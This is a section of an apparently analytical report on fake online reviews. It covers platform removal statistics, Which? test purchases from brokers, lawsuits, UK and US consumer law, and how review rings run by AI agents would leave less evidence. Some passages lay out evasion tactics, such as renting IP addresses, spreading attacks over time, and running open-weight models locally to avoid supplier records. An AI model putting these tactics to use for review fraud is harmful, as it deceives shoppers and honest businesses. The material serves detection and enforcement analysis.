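### Figures from four other platforms

The latest figures from Amazon, Google, Tripadvisor and Yelp are harder to compare than they look. They come from Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026), Samantaray's Google post *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (2026), a Tripadvisor press release (2025) and a Yelp press release summarising its 2025 Trust & Safety Report.

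| Platform and year | Blocked or removed | Submitted | What the platform counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | "hundreds of millions" | Not given | Suspected fakes blocked before they appeared |
| Google Maps, 2025 | Over 292 million | About 1.3 billion | Reviews that broke Google's policies |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 2.7 million | 31.1 million | Fraudulent reviews |
| Yelp, 2025 | About 2.4 million | About 22 million | Reviews removed by staff or through account closures |

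The Google total adds the reviews it published to those it blocked or removed.

Amazon said it blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews in 2022, more than 250 million in 2023 and more than 275 million in 2024. Its wording for 2025 is less precise and doesn't show whether the number rose or fell. Amazon also says that tens of millions of customers post reviews or ratings each year. Even if there were 90 million of them, the 2024 figure would come to three blocked reviews for each of them. Much of the count therefore probably comes from accounts that post in bulk. Recruited shoppers review only what they order, so the total could fall by half without any change in the trade in refunded reviews.

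Amazon says that before publishing a review, it uses graph neural networks and language models to examine relationships between accounts, sign-in patterns, review history and unusual behaviour. It also warns that poor grammar doesn't necessarily indicate fraud and that a product collecting reviews quickly "might simply be great". So Amazon combines the evidence that agents can change most easily with private records and links between accounts. It doesn't publish how many fakes each kind of signal catches, so outsiders can't compare how well the signals work.

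When Amazon is unsure about a review, its investigators look for more evidence before acting, but some fakes still stay up. The estimate that one in eight verified five-star reviews on Amazon is part of a coordinated recruitment structure came from reviews that Amazon had published.

Google's total covers every kind of policy violation, not only fake reviews. In the same year, Google restricted posting by more than 782,000 accounts, or about one for every 370 reviews it blocked or removed. Unless those accounts posted an extraordinary number of reviews, many other accounts lost a review but could still post. That may be fair to a customer who broke a minor rule, but it also lets a ring keep using accounts that are expensive to replace.

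Google has also introduced a defence against extortion by people who post fake one-star reviews and demand money to remove them. When it detects a sudden spike in spam, it removes the fakes, pauses new reviews on the business's profile, alerts the owner and explains the pause to visitors. This should work better than burst detection usually does, because extortion relies on frightening the owner with a sudden fall in the rating. Agents could spread the attack over months, but that would make the threat much weaker. The pause also blocks honest reviews, so a competitor might trigger one deliberately.

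Fraudulent reviews made up 8.7% of submissions to Tripadvisor in 2024, up from 2.1% in 2018. Their number more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, which mentions both stronger detection and a stricter policy. A stricter policy can raise the fraudulent share even if nobody's behaviour changes, because reviews that used to count as acceptable now count as fraud.

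Of Tripadvisor's fraudulent reviews, 54% were "boosting", in which owners, employees or other people connected with a business praise it. These insiders can supply first-hand detail. Tripadvisor linked another group of 360,000 removed reviews to schemes that reward staff for positive reviews, and some of these reviews may describe real stays.

Yelp's staff removed 11% of the reviews contributed in 2025, up from 3% in 2024, an increase of roughly 1.8 million reviews. This increase may not reflect more activity by review rings, because Yelp also removes the reviews of any account it closes for deceptive or abusive behaviour. In 2025 it closed more than 889,800 fake accounts that belonged to telephone scams impersonating airline support, and two reviews per account would explain the whole increase. It closed just under 2,000 accounts for taking part in review-exchange rings or similar activity.

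Yelp left another 17% of its reviews on the site but did not recommend them, about the same share as the year before. Its software uses hundreds of signals to decide which reviews to recommend, and in 2025 the company made it better at spotting reviews with too little detail about the experience. That change may also keep short reviews by honest customers from being recommended.

Yelp filtered nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews in 2025, or about 2.3% of submissions. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 in 2024, or 0.7%, and says it removes AI-written text to avoid a "sea of sameness". The figures cover different years, and nobody outside the companies knows how many AI-written reviews their detectors missed. They also include reviews by honest customers who used a chatbot, so they don't measure how many reviews agents posted.

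Yelp gives more detail about signals in its public warnings. In 2025 it placed 363 alerts on business pages after finding many suspicious positive reviews from one IP address, or reviews by people who may belong to a review-trading group. It placed another 128 after receiving evidence that someone had offered payment or another incentive for reviews. An agent ring can avoid the single-address pattern by renting more addresses. Evidence of an offer is harder to suppress because the recipient may keep the message.

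### Buying reviews to test the filters

Outsiders can test a platform by buying reviews for a business they control. They know these reviews are fake, so they don't need the platform's labels. In 2022, Which? bought reviews for an invented company, Gold Lion Labs, from a broker who sold them for Facebook, Google and Trustpilot.

On Google, 19 reviews appeared within a week. On Trustpilot, 19 five-star reviews appeared within three weeks and gave the company a score of 4.6, compared with a category average of 3.6. One of the Trustpilot reviews, posted in French by two accounts within two days of each other, said that the company and its reviews were fake. A check for copied wording would have caught the second copy, and the text alone should have been enough to flag either one.

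On Facebook, 11 reviews went up in one day, and Which? traced the 19 profiles behind its reviews to 168 other businesses. All 19 had also given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. One profile had reviewed a mechanic in London, a bed shop near Leeds, a wheel repairer in Texas and a removal firm in Canada. A density detector is meant to find such links between unrelated clients. Which? found them by reading public profiles, but Facebook either missed them or didn't act on them.

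Reporting the profiles had limited effect. Facebook first removed 18 of the 29 that Which? had flagged, and took more than a month to remove the rest. The three platforms eventually deleted more than a thousand reviews because of the investigation, all of which had got past the filters. Which? had needed only a few purchases from a broker to find them.

The test doesn't give the platforms' recall, because Which? reported only how many reviews appeared, and the broker may have tried many more times or replaced those that failed. To estimate recall, a tester would need to know about every attempt. Twenty planted reviews would usually be enough to distinguish the first explanation for 2025 in the table from one in which recall hadn't improved, because about eight should survive if Trustpilot caught 61% of fakes, but only one or two if it caught 93%. The tester should use several brokers, because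 a platform that recognises one broker's accounts may remove all of that broker's reviews together.

Another business in the investigation had a near-perfect Trustpilot score despite a public warning for misleading behaviour. People who had reviewed no other business left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot says more than 23 million people posted their first review in 2025, about one for every three reviews submitted. A ring of single-use accounts can therefore hide among many honest newcomers, but a page where nine in ten reviewers are newcomers is still unusual. The platform would have to compare businesses of the same kind, because a firm that emails every customer an invitation to leave a review will also attract first-time reviewers.

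Which? also found fake negative reviews. In 2021, 11 of them cut a sole trader's Facebook rating from five stars to less than three overnight. Some came from the same profiles that later praised Gold Lion Labs, so the broker's accounts, or accounts it shared with others, posted both positive and negative reviews. The trader's customers reported the reviews, but Facebook told them the reviews broke no rules. Facebook, like Tripadvisor for hotels, let people post reviews without a purchase.

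Other purchases and follow-ups show how quickly the trade recovers. In January 2021, Walsh (2021) and colleagues at Which? signed up with review sellers and traced their reviewers to nearly 50 Google business listings. When Which? repeated the exercise for Gold Lion Labs the following year, the reviews still appeared. It had also returned to five Facebook groups that it exposed in 2018 and found four still active, with nearly 70,000 members. In 2023 it found more than a dozen groups trading reviews. According to the Jersey Evening Post, Which? estimated that the groups it had reported over the years had at least 1.16 million members in total.

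EcomCrew bought a $5 review from a broker whose website was still running after Amazon announced it had shut the broker down. EcomCrew points out that many brokers operate from countries such as India and Bangladesh, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. One broker told Which? that none of its clients had had a problem in eight years. That is a sales pitch, but the threat of detection does little to deter clients who believe it.

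### What lawsuits uncover

Amazon has sued review brokers since 2015. Lawsuits can produce evidence that detection systems can't access, because a court can order a broker, a payment company or a web host to hand over records. Without those records, a platform that suspects 40 reviews of being fake can only guess about each one. An invoice for all 40 would show that they were bought, even if their wording varied and they were posted over a long period.

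In August 2025 Amazon's lawyers announced their largest victory over a review network. A judge in Washington state ordered more than 75 website domains transferred to Amazon, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law firm that handled the case. The operators had used fraudulent Amazon customer accounts to buy and review their clients' products. Some brokers therefore already control the accounts that make purchases, instead of recruiting shoppers. Agents could take over that kind of business with less disruption than one that depends on real customers.

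The same operators offered negative reviews of competitors' products. In their Facebook groups, He and colleagues saw no such reviews for sale, so part of the trade lies outside those groups, although an advertisement doesn't prove that anybody bought the service. The operators also tried to sell seller accounts with false documents to sellers whom Amazon had suspended. A suspended seller could therefore buy a new identity and positive reviews from one supplier, and that supplier's business records could connect the suspended shop with its replacement.

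Other complaints show that brokers sell more than reviews. Amazon (2024) describes one service that sold "Helpful" votes, which move a review up the page, and another whose operators reported negative reviews in the hope that Amazon would remove them. Bought votes can mislead researchers as well as shoppers, because the Amazon benchmark for graph detectors takes its labels from "Helpful" votes. A ring that buys these votes can therefore be labeled honest in the benchmark.

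In March 2024, Amazon won a judgment in a 2022 lawsuit against a company that sold fake seller feedback and helped ineligible sellers open new accounts. The court ordered the defendants to give up their profits. The payments used to calculate those profits can also identify the company's clients.

Legal cases are slow. In July 2024 Amazon and the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that publishes business profiles and customer reviews, filed their first joint suit against a broker. In June 2026 they won a permanent injunction, lawyers' fees and the broker's domains (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The case took 23 months, while the median recruiting campaign in He and colleagues' study lasted six days. By July 2025 the two organisations had sued a second group of operators who advertised verified five-star Amazon reviews.

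Domains are also cheap to replace. Amazon says that when one operation is shut down, criminal networks "simply restart elsewhere". It reports that more than 40 brokers and related websites stopped targeting its store in 2025 because of its legal action. Without knowing how many new ones opened, nobody can tell whether the trade shrank. A better measure would be the price and delivery time of a fake review before and after each judgment. If brokers charge more or take longer after a judgment, the lawsuits have made fake reviews harder to supply, even if new websites appear.

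Arrests may be harder to recover from. Amazon says it worked with Chinese police in 2025 to detain 151 brokers who had recruited or deceived people into opening seller accounts in their own names. Networks needed the brokers to find real people who could pass Amazon's checks of new sellers' identity documents, bank statements and addresses, and each of those people is a possible witness.

Brokers' client lists would also help researchers. The Facebook broker in the Which? investigation claimed to have supplied nearly 16,000 reviews to 570 customers. If its records listed every order, they would identify 570 businesses that bought reviews, without relying on a platform's filter. Dates or links to individual reviews would identify the fakes, and a platform could then measure how many of them it had missed. But the sample would over-represent brokers who advertise openly enough to get sued,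 and a detector that catches their reviews might miss those of a more careful operator.

Courts and platforms also have reason to protect reviewers' identities, because businesses sometimes use legal threats to silence honest critics. Yelp says it avoided handing over personal information for 99% of the accounts targeted by legal demands in 2025. A company that wants to unmask a ring on Yelp can expect resistance, even if its complaint is genuine.

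### Consumer law in the United States and Britain

The FTC's 2024 rule applies to businesses that buy fake reviews as well as those that sell them, with penalties of up to tens of thousands of dollars per violation. The size of the fine matters less to sellers than whether they expect to be caught. Suppose the penalty is $50,000 and the FTC punishes one fake review in 5,000. The expected penalty is $10, so the recruited shopper's review of the kettle costs $34.37 instead of $24.37, and the seller needs 4.3 extra sales to recover it instead of 3.0. If the FTC punishes only one in 100,000, the expected penalty is 50 cents, which hardly matters.

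The FTC pursued bought reviews before the rule existed. In 2019, it brought its first case over paid reviews on an independent shopping site. It alleged that the owner of a company selling a weight-loss supplement had paid a website to post Amazon reviews, and had told the website's operator that the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. A message like that shows the buyer's intent, which no analysis of the reviews could establish.

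Britain has banned fake reviews, and undisclosed paid ones, since April 2025. The law also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide without going to court that a company has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA can also fine a company up to 1% of turnover for failing to provide information it has asked for.

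The CMA's first five formal cases on reviews, opened in March 2026, look rather different from Amazon's lawsuits. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* describes investigations into whether the funeral company Dignity asked its staff to write positive reviews and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. The cases against Autotrader and Feefo concern one-star reviews that may have gone unpublished, and the Just Eat case concerns a rating system that may have inflated scores. The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced the cases.

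None of the five cases involves a broker. The companies have names, offices and turnover, which makes them easier to investigate than an anonymous website in another country. Investigators can also interview staff and customers, who would have evidence of the alleged conduct. A detector might not flag a discount sent to a real customer.

Outside these cases, the CMA has mostly relied on persuasion. It checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54, of which 90% made changes. In January 2025, Google promised to improve its detection and to sanction businesses that benefit from fake reviews (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Amazon also gave undertakings that year, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. Sanctions on the business are useful against agents because a ring can replace an account more easily than a restaurant can replace its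 name and premises. However, they require good evidence because a competitor could frame the restaurant.

Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 investigations, seven settled cases and more than £11.8 million in fines under the CMA's new powers by October 2026. These figures cover all consumer law, including cases about airlines and car parks, so the fines were not necessarily over reviews.

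These rules still apply when a business uses an agent. In November 2026, when Meta launched a personal AI agent in Britain, CMA (2026) repeated that consumer protection law applies to AI agents as it does to any other product or service. A seller that uses software to arrange fake reviews still publishes them to attract customers, and it would struggle to blame the software for an order it paid for.

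Regulators are also examining the platforms. Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The bureau has made no finding.

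Investigations like these could fill the gaps in removal counts. A regulator could ask a platform for random samples of its published reviews and its removed reviews, and have independent investigators check them against orders, devices and payments. The investigators could use the published sample to estimate how many fakes survive, and the removed sample to estimate how many honest reviewers had their reviews removed. This audit would miss refunds made outside the platform, so the regulator would also need test purchases or brokers' records.

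### A ring that recruits nobody

A ring that relies on software has fewer witnesses than one that relies on people. The evidence also depends on whether a broker runs the ring for many clients or a seller runs it privately.

| Evidence | Broker with recruited shoppers | Broker with agent-run accounts | Seller with its own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment posts and shoppers' messages | Yes | No | No |
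| Refunds to shoppers | Yes | No | No |
| Advertisements to sellers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payments and orders from clients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Purchases of accounts, phone numbers or devices | Few | Yes | Yes |
| Reviews on the client's or seller's page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Recruitment posts are among the best evidence outsiders have. He et al., Overgoor et al. and Which? all used Facebook groups, and Yelp monitors such groups too. In 2025 Yelp identified more than 1,100 groups, posts or people trying to trade or pay for reviews, and sent over 1,020 reports to other platforms, which acted on 60% of them. Trustpilot submitted 76 takedown requests in one year. If brokers stopped recruiting, researchers would lose their main source of products known to have bought reviews, and Yelp and Trustpilot would find less to report.

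Replacing recruited shoppers with agents also removes the risk that one of them reports the arrangement. If each of 40 shoppers has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. But the broker still needs clients, because they provide the money. If each of 100 clients has the same 1% chance of exposing the business by confessing or being careless, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

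Clients can still be identified even if they never learn how the broker produces the reviews, because they have to find the service, name the page that needs reviews and pay. In the larger Singapore case, replacing the recruited posters with agents would have removed those people as witnesses, but the clients' orders would still have existed. A broker can take cryptocurrency, delete messages and use several business names, but each client may keep its own copy of the deal, and the reviews on the client's page show who benefited.

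A seller that runs its own agents has no broker who could inform on it or list it as a client. Investigators would have to look for its purchases of accounts and phone numbers, its employees, and any records held by the company that supplies the language model. If the seller runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no supplier would have records of its use. Small sellers with no staff would then leave the least evidence outside the platform, and a regulator would need the platform's records of accounts, devices and orders to build a case.
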